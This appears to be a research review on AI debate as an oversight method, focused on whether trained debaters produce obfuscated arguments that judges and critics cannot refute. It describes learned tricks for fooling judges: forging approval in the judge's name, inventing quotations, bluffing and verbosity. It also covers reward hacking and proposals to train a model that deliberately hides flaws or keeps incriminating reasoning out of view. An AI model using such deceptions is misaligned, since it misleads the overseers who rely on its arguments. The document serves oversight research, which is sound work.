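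Both players began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. The critic's training used the Brier score, the squared difference between the critic's probability that a claim is true and the claim's actual truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The proposer earned rewards for choosing claims that the critic had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

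The critic's score fluctuated throughout training without steady improvement, and its accuracy hovered around 60%. The proposer's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its behaviour had moved, was almost flat. The researchers write that a frozen proposer would probably have behaved much the same.

The proposer barely changed during training, so it did not converge on any strategy, honest or dishonest. This makes it hard to accept the claim that the agents converged on degenerate strategies. The proposer also had few opportunities to learn a strategy, because the experiment ran for up to 100 iterations and updated it only every fifth one, or at most about 20 times. A penalty for departing from the original model further limited how much it could change.

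Guan and Hou argue that the failure was structural and not just a matter of scale, because the assumptions behind the protocol's guarantees didn't hold in training. The theory assumes, for example, that the critic's probabilities are accurate and that the proposer can learn to exploit any errors in them. But models too small for the task would also violate those assumptions. The researchers also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, which did no better, but those runs were short too. The largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations. The researchers list model size and computing power among their limitations, and the debate they print from the three-billion-parameter model supports the explanation that the models were too small. In that debate, the first smaller claim doesn't represent the original one, and the next has no direct connection to the first.

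A proposer must be able to divide a claim into plausible, related parts to build an obfuscated argument, and testing whether the argument works requires a critic that can catch ordinary mistakes. These models could do neither reliably, so their failure is poor evidence about whether the protocol prevents obfuscation or whether training produces it. The failure does show that incentives that are correct in theory may give a real model very little to learn from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who designed the protocol, had anticipated that experiments might need some flexibility in the rules for training to succeed.

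### Which tricks could an able opponent refute?

The most conspicuous behaviours in the two mathematics experiments all fooled a judge, but an opponent with a chance to reply could have countered each one. These include tricks by a critic, which can lead the judge to accept the false claim that a solution is wrong.

| Learned behaviour | What an able opponent could reply | Why it isn't obfuscation |
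|---|---|---|
| Condemning every solution as incomplete | Ask which step is missing | The judge has no plausible chain of steps to inspect |
| Agreeing first, then attacking | Quote the earlier agreement | The opponent can show the contradiction if it speaks afterwards |
| Inventing a quotation | Show the judge the real text | The opponent knows exactly what is false |
| Writing approval in the judge's name | Point out who wrote it | Honest solutions don't need it |
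| Overwhelming the judge with a long critique | Identify the weak points, given enough space | The judge's preference for length does the work |

Wrong solutions with skipped steps or unjustified claims are harder to classify. Suppose a proposer writes that, by symmetry, an expression reaches its maximum when three variables are equal. This is true of many competition problems and false of others. The line looks sound to a judge who reads it alone, because the claim is familiar and correct solutions often make it without further proof.

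Whether the argument is obfuscated then depends on what the critic can show. The critic can easily say that the step lacks a proof, but it can say the same about a correct solution. To locate the flaw, it has to show that symmetry fails in this case, perhaps by giving three unequal values that produce a larger result. If an equally able critic can't do that with a similar amount of computation, and the judge accepts the solution, all four conditions may hold. A critic that points out a gap therefore hasn't necessarily found the flaw. Kenton and colleagues report that the critic learned to identify skipped steps, but they don't say how often the skipped step was also the false one.

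The researchers' published examples don't meet this standard for obfuscation. One sentence about when letter 9 arrives would expose the error in the secretary solution, and the critic did expose the false minimum. But the researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often a critic noticed a gap but failed to show that it mattered. There is also no count of such solutions from before training for comparison.

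The judge's verdicts stayed stable in the main debate runs, which is decent evidence that successful obfuscation was not widespread on those problems. If the judge had begun accepting many more wrong solutions, its score would have fallen, unless it improved elsewhere at the same time. But this evidence applies to a judge that can solve most of the problems alone, and such a judge may reject a wrong answer even if nobody locates the flaw. The judge also ruled only on the final answer. A flawed solution can end in a correct answer, so, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a judge that has spotted a flaw in the reasoning may still have to work out the right answer for itself.

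In one unsuccessful experiment with no critic, the researchers asked the proposer to write its solution as short numbered steps, hoping that the judge would find them easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions, and the judge's performance eventually deteriorated faster. The researchers suspect that the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics, but they didn't analyse the outputs in detail. False answers made of small, acceptable-looking steps could also produce this result. Somebody should read those solutions and see whether a critic can find the errors.

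### Why easy tricks may come first

Kenton and colleagues also trained models on a fifth of the data. The model rewarded according to the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones, and the gap in reward was smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. They conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning to solve them. A likely reason is that a model can exploit the same weakness in the judge on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

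If so, training is likely to produce crude tricks before obfuscation. A debater that writes approval in the judge's name can win without knowing anything about the problem. An obfuscated argument needs a new set of plausible steps for each question, and the opponent must fail to find the flaw in them. As in the QuALITY debates, the extra effort adds little reward while a simple bluff still wins.

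A better judge, a rebuttal and a word limit all make bluffing less effective. The proposer can then gain by solving the problem correctly, and in the published runs it mostly seems to have done that. On problems it can't solve, its remaining way to win is to make a mistake that neither the judge nor the critic can expose. Experiments that successfully control judge exploitation may therefore be the best place to look for obfuscation, but they have hardly begun.

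### Nobody marked the wrong step

None of the three teams measured the localisation rate. Kenton and colleagues had a reference answer for every problem, so they knew which solutions ended in the wrong answer, but not where each one first went wrong. Measuring the rate would require marking the first wrong step in each solution, by hand or with a strong model, and comparing it with the critic's objection. Wells and colleagues published complete transcripts for 20 questions at six stages of training, which would allow a small study of this kind. However, the sample may contain very few wrong solutions because their model already solved most of its questions.

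Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, mention only three studies that trained debaters: the QuALITY experiment by Arnesen and colleagues and the two on mathematics. Their own experiment compared types of judge, using untrained debaters. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while results for AI judges were mixed, and some became less accurate. The bluffs that worked on a small AI judge might therefore work less well on people, or people might fall for different ones. Nobody has yet trained debaters by reinforcement learning on the verdicts of live human judges.

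Another recent self-play study, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), had no critic to point out flaws. Its models learned to produce wrong answers that seemed plausible to a judge with no reference answer. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it first had to commit to its own answer. It evidently accepted most of them because it was rating plausibility instead of solving the problem. Having the judge answer first works only if it can find the right answer unaided, and debate is meant for questions too hard for the judge to answer alone.

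## Can experiments without training answer the question?

Many debate experiments prompt existing models to play proposer or critic and leave their weights unchanged. These experiments can show which mistakes a critic currently overlooks. Selecting the outputs that win also gives a rough preview of what training would reward, but only for behaviour the model already shows fairly often, and obfuscated arguments may be very rare before training.

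### Debates with nothing hidden

Most earlier debate experiments relied on texts hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. In several of them, including mathematics, programming and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy. But on tasks without a hidden text, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone, and a judge that was the same model as the debaters did worse after reading a debate than when answering alone.

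The debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the one that a model rated most persuasive, a method called best-of-N. This seemed to make them more persuasive than a single attempt did, but it didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate. The researchers call this a mildly negative sign for debate training, because best-of-N is meant to stand in for training. They also warn that experiments on models that haven't been trained to debate are weak evidence of what training would produce.

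They then read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge itself had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge did not use this information. Debaters had little opportunity to obfuscate in these debates anyway, because the researchers had created the wrong answers by negating statements in a correct chain of reasoning.

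### What a weak judge needs from a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a team led by Palaestra Research studied when a critic helps. One model wrote a solution, and a second copy of the model acted as critic. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was right. The critic was allowed to agree with the solution, so it didn't have to attack correct ones. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

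The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and on wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.378. The table shows, in hundredths, how much higher this score was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution itself in a reviewed sample of its correct verdicts.

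| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

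In the three pairings that improved, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what each side had said.

The researchers conclude that a critic helps only when it is the better classifier and the judge checks what it says. This is plausible, but they tested only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so the results can't show that both are necessary. The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. In the first pairing, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had a simpler prompt. It fell to 3.3 when the researchers kept the original prompt but used the 122B model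 as the judge too, because the stronger judge caught more mistakes without help.

Later speeches made almost no difference. In the pairings that gained, judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether they read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening.

### Flaws that the critic misses

In those pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A judge that depends this much on its critic will probably miss most of the flaws the critic misses. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, so the judge was likely to make the same mistake.

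*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same team's blog account of the work, reports that with the Qwen3.5-122B critic, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of the drop arises because critics make more mistakes on hard questions, which are hard for the judge too. The models in each pairing also came from the same family and may share blind spots.

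The team suspects that the judge mostly accepted the critic's view without real scrutiny. The checking rates of nearly 100% in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only verdicts that the judge got right. They don't show how carefully the judge checked when the critic had misled it.

An obfuscated argument would cause a different problem, because the critic might detect that a solution is wrong without being able to locate the error. The judge would then have no specific claim to check, and if it accepted objections without checking them, it would reward the critic for objecting to everything. Checking the critic's claims therefore helps mainly with flaws that the critic can locate.

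The researchers write that the concern about obfuscated arguments does "not directly apply" to their debates, which don't have the structure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse. That is fair as a comment on the theory, but a wrong solution would still get past this kind of debate if no equally able critic could find its flaw.

In two of the team's pilot debates about mathematics, the critic accepted steps it should have challenged. In one, a proposer concluded that a problem about sharing candies among 25 students had the answer 300. The critic called the derivation "logically sound", although the official answer is different. In the other, the proposer assumed without proof that the sequence maximising a certain ratio falls by equal amounts at each step. The critic accepted this before doing any arithmetic, and the final answer happened to be right. The critic had no stake in winning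 and may not have looked hard enough, so neither case shows that it couldn't have found the problem.

One commenter on the blog post objected that this is a "scaffolded grader" and not a debate, because the critic is free to agree. The researchers accepted that their game isn't adversarial and said they planned to train models on both this version and the zero-sum one. Their results are therefore better evidence about whether models can find each other's flaws than about how models behave when they compete.

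### When the answer key is wrong

The same team found that benchmark errors could cause false alarms in any study of obfuscation. They had earlier run debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and traced many of the bad verdicts to such errors. Their automated review flagged at least one problem in 57% of the tasks.

One task was to write a program that returns a series covering every day in a date range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs correctly returned ten days. The judge approved them, but the benchmark's test required nine and marked both wrong.

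The argument had no flaw, but in an experiment on obfuscation this case would look like a success for the liar. The judge accepted a supposedly false answer, each step looked sound and an equally able opponent couldn't find a mistake. If obfuscated arguments are rare, a few such errors in the answer key could easily outnumber them, so someone would have to find the actual flaw in each apparent case before counting it.

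### Imitating self-play by selection

Arcadia Alignment, the research group behind *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, went further by putting pressure on both players without training either. Khan and colleagues had used best-of-N to choose persuasive speeches in the QuALITY debates. Arcadia's version is nested, so the strength of a solution depends on how well it survives the critiques, and the strength of a critique can depend on the rebuttals. It works as follows:

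1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a question, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each. In the longer version, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. The judge reads each of the resulting debates and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is right. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes".
3. The researchers average the scores for each solution, giving more weight to the critiques that hurt it most.
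4. They rank the solutions by these averages and give more weight to those near the top. Proposer accuracy is the share of the weight that falls on correct solutions.

The weights imitate drawing *n* items at random from a pool of *N*, with replacement, and keeping the best. If the items are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the probability of selecting the item of rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

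The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. With *N* = 50 and *n* = 10, the top item has an 18.3% chance of selection, up from 2% with a single draw, and the bottom half has a combined chance of about 0.1%. For the critic, the best item is the critique that leaves the judge least convinced by the solution.

Selecting the strongest critiques can change which solution wins. Suppose solution A scores 0.8 on average against typical critiques but only 0.3 against the strongest ones, while solution B scores 0.7 and 0.6. The proposer should choose A against an ordinary critic and B against a strong one. Because the formula gives the probabilities directly, the researchers can vary the pressure on each player separately without generating new text.

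### Where selection lowered accuracy

A complete set of debates takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model and costs roughly $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, plus about $3 for judging. The researchers also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and used three weaker open-weight models as judges. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, made up of programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time.

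With no critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it made the judge more confident while accuracy fell. Adding a critic countered this effect on the programming problems and also helped on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate also did better than giving the proposer extra thinking time, but on the Lean proofs the extra thinking time worked better.

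Selecting the strongest critiques instead of typical ones made no measurable difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. The researchers don't rule out that a stronger critic helps. As they select more heavily, their results depend on fewer critiques, and the added noise could have hidden a small benefit. The questions may also have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too weak, for a better critic to matter.

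A follow-up comment under the post suggests another reason. Extra critiques average out noise in the judge's scores and let the critic choose its best attack. Averaging had a large effect, but choosing had very little, except on programs with rebuttals. The "typical" critic in the main comparison already had the benefit of averaging over 50 critiques, so choosing the best one could add less. A critic that gets one attempt at each solution might gain more from being stronger.

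Results also differed between questions, even though the overall result was null. On five of the ten programming problems, accuracy rose because the stronger critiques contained working counterexamples. Accuracy fell on another problem, the one described earlier in which the critic blamed the program's search routine without finding an input that made it fail. Even a critic choosing the best of ten attempts couldn't find such an input.

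The critic had no private reasoning and couldn't run code. A short script comparing the routine with an exhaustive search would probably have found a failing input quickly. But the proposer had the same restrictions, so this program might meet the condition about an equally able opponent. If it does, flaws that are hard to locate can occur without debate training.

### One output in 10,000

Selection can only find what a model already writes. If one solution in 10,000 is an obfuscated argument, the chance that 50 draws contain at least one is 1 − 0.9999^50, or about 0.5%. Across all 28 questions, with 1,400 solutions, the chance is about 13%. A 50% chance of seeing one on a single question would require about 6,900 solutions, which would cost about $69,000 at Arcadia's rate of $10 per solution.

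Even if the pool contains such an argument, selecting the best of *n* draws multiplies its probability by at most *n*. With *n* = 10, an argument that occurs once in 10,000 attempts can become no more common than one in 1,000.

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because it updates the model and then samples from the updated version. Suppose an obfuscated argument wins whenever it occurs, and training doubles its frequency at each of 12 stages. Its frequency would rise from one output in 10,000 to about 41%. Training also has to produce the first example by chance, but a run that generates 100,000 solutions would contain about ten at the original rate. Training could also strengthen the parts of the strategy separately. The model might win a few extra debates by choosing sub-claims that are hard to check, long before it learned to build a whole argument out of them.

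Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe the same contrast in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They write that best-of-*n* "searches very locally around the initial policy", meaning the model's original behaviour, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence from the original model is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for ten draws and only 2.9 for fifty.

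Arcadia's defence of best-of-*n* also rests on work by Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's outputs against the small models. With both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning, the large model's score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued. The relationship between the large and small models' scores looked similar for both methods.

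Arcadia Alignment therefore argues that selection shows which direction training would push a model, though training would push it further. As evidence that the pressure is strong enough, they note that selection changes the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points and that over-optimisation already appears with ten draws. They acknowledge that the comparison with training is less straightforward with two players.

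This is a good reply to the objection that best-of-N is too weak to reveal anything. It shows that selection can expose mistakes that already appeal to the judge and occur often enough to turn up in a small pool, but not that selection can reach a strategy the model almost never uses. The similar curves in Gao and colleagues' study describe average scores, and two methods could produce the same decline in accuracy through different kinds of wrong answer.

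Arcadia's method also treats every question separately, so it can't show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on the next. The researchers recognise that training might favour ways of exploiting a judge that work on any question. For instance, the proposer in the Google DeepMind experiment learned to write approval of its own work into nearly every solution. If it rarely did this at first, a sample of 50 solutions could easily have contained no examples.

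### How much would each result be worth?

A positive result would be finding more obfuscated arguments among the solutions most likely to win than in a random sample, after confirming that the flaws are real and that an equally able critic can't locate them. This would show that the model can already write such arguments and that the judge favours them. Training on the judge's verdicts would then probably make them more common, unless the model found an easier way to win.

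A null result would be much less informative. If careful readers found no obfuscated arguments among 50 solutions to a question, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding none among all 1,400 would lower this limit to about 0.2%, which is still 20 times the rate in the example above. That would be decent evidence that the model doesn't often obfuscate on questions like these, but almost no evidence about what it would do after thousands of training steps.

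Arcadia's researchers measured the accuracy of the solutions but didn't count how many flaws the critic could locate, so their published results aren't evidence either way on this point. Their transcripts are available on request, and the natural ones to read first would be those with wrong solutions that kept a high score even against the strongest critiques.

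## What experiment could detect obfuscation?

Two of the researchers who first studied debate think later experiments were poorly suited to detecting obfuscated arguments. They discussed this in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post about their protocol. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper and now works with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote that follow-on experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He meant scalable oversight experiments in general, and he thought this had led to too little empirical work on the details.

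Beth Barnes, who ran the physics debates of 2020, agreed. She would prefer well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wants researchers to test whether the judge got the right answer "with very high reliability", instead of whether debate beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Studying small margins takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that this high standard had set her experiments apart from some later ones.

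A sample-size calculation supports her. In the student debates about short stories, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% probability would take about 260 debates in each condition. But a claim that a debate protocol is right 99% of the time can be tested with only 20 debates, which leaves room to make each one long and difficult. Three wrong verdicts would be enough to reject the claim, because a protocol that accurate would produce that many errors in only about one in a thousand sets of 20 debates.

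A study of 20 debates will probably miss a strategy that debaters use only occasionally, so a good design would combine thousands of automated debates with a much smaller number that people judge slowly.

### Questions that leave room to obfuscate

UK AISI has asked researchers to build a set of debate questions on which "a dishonest system could successfully use" obfuscation. Its agenda lists this as an established problem, separately from those on which AISI knows of no earlier work. Irving wrote in 2025 that AISI hoped for more datasets of this kind. It isn't clear whether anyone has published one since.

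A suitable question would have four properties:

- The debaters can usually tell whether an answer is right, but the judge can't.
- An honest argument for the right answer needs many steps, and fails if any of them is false.
- The experimenter can find out which steps are false.
- The untrained model gets some of the questions right and some wrong.

The requirement about many necessary steps comes from the theory. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. A liar can copy the form of these arguments, which are the unstable ones described earlier.

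The model's initial accuracy affects whether the experiment can detect obfuscation. If the model can solve nearly every question, it will usually earn more reward by solving them than by hiding mistakes. If it can solve hardly any, the experimenter has no honest arguments to compare with the false ones.

During training, the proposer should choose its own answer, as in the original game, because the experiment tests what a model does when nobody tells it to lie. But as the proposer improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, leaving fewer false arguments to study. To collect more, the experimenter can assign the proposer wrong answers in some extra debates at each measurement. Those results should be reported separately, because they show what the model can do when it has to defend a false claim, which may differ from what it does by choice.

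### Finding out which steps are false

To score localisation, the experimenter has to know which step of an argument is wrong, but most answer keys give only the final answer. Experts can mark the errors by hand, as they did for the five datasets in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Material | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly on mathematics and science | GPT-4 corrupted a step in an expert's solution |
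| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 hard science questions | GPT-4 drafted false solutions, and experts revised most of them |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | Models argued for both answers to each question |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug |

GPQA Diamond Plus comes closest to what a study of obfuscation needs. Its false solutions have numbered steps, and an expert has recorded which step contains the first error. The researchers asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet and check the calculations.

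Recchia and colleagues tested whether five models could recognise that a solution was flawed and whether they could identify the error. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at recognising flawed solutions, but much worse at identifying the errors. A model can therefore fail to locate a flaw it has detected even when nobody has trained an opponent to hide it.

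Expert marking is slow, and experts disagree. The clinicians who reviewed the medical answers spent a median of 29 minutes on each, and for 97 of the 319 questions neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. In the arguments about surgery, the two reviewers disagreed about whether a sentence was flawed in one in five cases (479 of 2,383). When Recchia and colleagues tested a single clinician on the medical answers, the clinician's description of the error matched the reference only 34.4% of the time. A critic with a localisation rate of 34% on those questions would be doing about as well as that clinician, but its low score might be mistaken for a sign of obfuscated arguments.

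These datasets don't supply what UK AISI asked for, because an expert found or planted each marked error. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the errors may differ from those made by models trained in debate. The datasets would be more useful for checking, before training starts, that a critic can find ordinary mistakes. They may be too easy even for that, since the models of early 2025 already matched the estimated performance of experts on most of them, though not on Lojban.

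Another way to learn which steps are true is to build the problem backwards from a secret answer, as in the factoring example of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. An experimenter who multiplies two primes knows which interval contains the smaller one, and so knows which of the proposer's claims is false. A computer can produce thousands of these problems, and adding digits makes the flaw harder to find. If half of the numbers really are prime, true and false arguments have exactly the same form.

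The drawback is that a proposer that has to defend "this number is prime" by dividing up the possible factors will produce an obfuscated argument whether or not training taught it to obfuscate. A puzzle with a planted solution leaves more of the strategy to the proposer. For example, the experimenter could draw up a secret school timetable, write 500 constraints that it satisfies, and ask whether any timetable satisfies them all. A proposer that answers no has to decide how to divide the possibilities into cases and argue that each one leads to a contradiction. That claim is certainly false for the case that includes the secret timetable. It may be false for others too, because other timetables might also work, so the experimenter would still need to run a solver on the other cases.

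In mathematics, a formal proof checker such as Lean could replace the expert. After a debate, the experimenter could translate each step into a formal statement and search for a proof of it or of its negation. If the search finds neither, the experimenter leaves the step unmarked, because a true statement can be very hard to prove. Translation can repair a flaw in the original argument by making a vague word precise. The debaters shouldn't have the checker if it takes little effort to use, since a critic who could check all 200 steps of an argument would find the false one.

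In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, suggested a less mathematical source of questions. In a "proof advice" problem, the debaters argue about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters, not the judge, can see the textbook's proof. The dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't show whether the textbook uses Y. The debaters have to argue about what makes a proof natural or clear, which resembles the judgment involved in giving research advice.

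With proof advice, an experimenter could reliably check the conclusion, because anyone with the book can look up the right answer. The experimenter couldn't check the steps, because there is no answer key for whether one proof is more natural than another. Both debaters also know what the book does, so the liar has nothing to hide from its opponent. Pfau proposed these questions to find out how often an honest debater can build a stable argument, and they are better suited to that. He wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such debates.

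No single source covers everything, so most of the training questions could be problems built backwards, with mathematics problems added to test whether the behaviour carries over to ordinary arguments. Experts could then mark a sample of the trained model's output against the correct solutions.

### The training run

The proposer and critic should start as copies of a model that can already find ordinary mistakes. They should receive the same number of training updates and the same computation per debate. If the proposer gets more training than the critic, flaws will become harder to find simply because the critic is weaker. Debates between saved checkpoints of the proposer and critic can show whether either has stopped improving. The judge's verdict should be the only source of reward, and the answer key should be used only for measurement.

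*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that critics without a word limit won by being verbose, which is a problem for experiments that need long arguments. Recursion avoids this by following only the steps that the critic disputes. The argument can then run to hundreds of steps while the judge reads only a few.

The rules should also remove easier ways to win, because a model that can win by bluffing has little reason to learn anything harder:

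1. Neither side gets the last word. Both submit their final statements at the same time.
2. A saved copy of each debater answers questions about what it meant, so that neither can change the meaning of a term halfway through.
3. An argument may not rely on an obscure source that the judge can't inspect.

The second rule is the cross-examination from the 2020 physics debates. *Cognitive Science*, another part of AISI's research agenda, notes that more recent experiments with human debaters haven't used it, and asks whether anyone can reproduce its benefits. People can't follow the rule exactly, because it requires a snapshot of the debater's mind at an earlier moment. With a language model, the experimenter only has to save the transcript up to that point and run the model again.

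The rule about sources could follow the one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Under the instructions to its judge, a solution may use well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but the judge must mark it wrong if it relies on an advanced theorem, a paper or a blog post without proving the result in full. The instructions also warn that the proposer may cite results that don't exist. Some honest proposers will lose because of a rule like this, but it stops the proposer from hiding a false step behind a reference.

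The experimenter should test both debaters before training and at several points during it, on questions that never appear in training. A debater may bluff early and obfuscate later, or adopt a strategy and then drop it, so a single test at the end could mislead. Each test should record the judge's verdicts, the critic's detection and localisation rates, and the proposer's accuracy. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether a change was due to chance.

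Some of the movement between checkpoints will be noise. When Guan and Hou ran repeated debates with models that weren't learning, their measurements still varied widely from one round to the next. Without a comparison like this, an experimenter could mistake a random dip in localisation for an effect of training. A few of their debates also appeared perfectly calibrated only because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability. Similarly, a critic that names no step because it ignored the format should count as a separate kind of failure.

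### Honest arguments of the same length

Suppose the critic's localisation rate falls from 70% to 25% during training, while the average argument grows from 20 steps to 80. The critic might do badly with any argument of 80 steps. To test this, the experimenter needs honest arguments that are as long and depend on as many steps.

An honest argument has no flaw to find, so the experimenter has to plant one. Barnes's comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post suggests how to use the result. She hopes for a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know which branch of an argument contained a flaw if there were one. This is why she worries less about the proof that a primality test works than about the list of claims about factors. Mathematicians have concepts that let them judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but nothing similar for deciding which interval contains a factor.

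The experimenter can test this by changing one step in each honest argument, adjusting the later steps to fit, and asking the critic to find the change. If the critic finds 75% of the planted errors in honest arguments of 80 steps but only 25% of the flaws in the proposer's own false arguments, length doesn't explain the difference. The false arguments would have to be built in a way that hides their flaws. If the critic finds 25% in both, long arguments on that subject are hard to check. Debate would still have a problem, because the judge couldn't rely on the critic, but the result would be weak evidence that training had taught the proposer to hide anything.

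This comparison is fair only if the planted errors are subtle. Models may need help to plant such errors, since experts changed 165 of the 198 solutions that GPT-4 drafted for GPQA Diamond Plus.

The experimenter can also use the honest arguments in the sorting test described earlier, in which judges read a few steps of each argument without hearing from the critic and say which arguments they trust.

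### Telling the critic where the flaw is

When a judge accepts a false argument, either the critic failed to find the flaw or the judge failed to appreciate it. An experimenter can tell which by replaying the end of the debate several times, telling the critic more each time, and seeing when the judge's verdict changes. The table shows two patterns that might appear, with invented numbers for 100 false arguments.

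| What the critic knows | Accepted, if the flaw is hard to find | Accepted, if the judge is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 60 | 60 |
| The claim is false | 58 | 59 |
| A correct solution to the problem | 35 | 57 |
| Which step is flawed, and why | 6 | 54 |

In the middle column, the judge rules correctly almost every time once the critic can point to the flaw, so the problem was that the critic couldn't find it. In the last column, the judge keeps accepting the false claim even after hearing exactly what is wrong with it. The proposer must be winning for a reason other than hiding the flaw, such as its style or the judge not understanding the subject.

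A judge might reject any step that a critic attacks with enough confidence. Telling the critic where the flaw is would then seem to overcome the obfuscation even if the judge had understood nothing. The experimenter should therefore also give critics false tips, by telling them that a sound step in an honest argument is wrong. Suppose the judge normally accepts 90 of 100 honest arguments. If it still accepts 85 when the critic has a false tip, then its rejection of false arguments when the critic knows the real flaw probably reflects the flaws themselves. If it accepts only 20, it is just deferring to the critic.

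Recchia and colleagues ran a test similar to the one in the third row of the table, but without a debate. They gave a model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its answer agreed with the experts' for 92.6% of the Modified TheoremQA solutions and 73.8% of those in GPQA Diamond Plus. The models did worse when they had only the flawed solution, so they were missing errors that they could recognise with the right information. On GPQA Diamond Plus, even a critic that has the correct solution may name a different step from the expert about a quarter of the time, so a localisation rate of 70% would be close to the maximum.

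Another version lets the critic read the proposer's private reasoning. One commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens when the proposer knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't. Irving answered that if the two models are similar and the critic can see the proposer's thoughts or context, the proposer shouldn't be able to hide anything from it. If this access lets the critic find the flaw, the proposer probably planted or noticed it. If the critic still can't find it, the proposer may not know where it is either. Critics should get this access only during measurement, because using it in training might teach the proposer to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

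### A model that obfuscates on purpose

If the experiment finds no obfuscation, the measurements may have missed it. The experimenter therefore also needs to run the test on a model known to obfuscate, to check that the test can detect it.

Researchers could build one by training a copy of the proposer on examples of the 2020 recipe, in which a liar keeps splitting a false claim into sub-claims that have even odds of being true. Reinforcement learning could then reward the copy when its final claim is false, the judge finds nothing wrong with the individual steps it checks, and the critic misidentifies the flawed step. The reward has to depend on the claim being false, as it did for OpenAI's sneaky prover. Otherwise the model may drift back to solving the problems correctly, as a proposer told to plant mistakes did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

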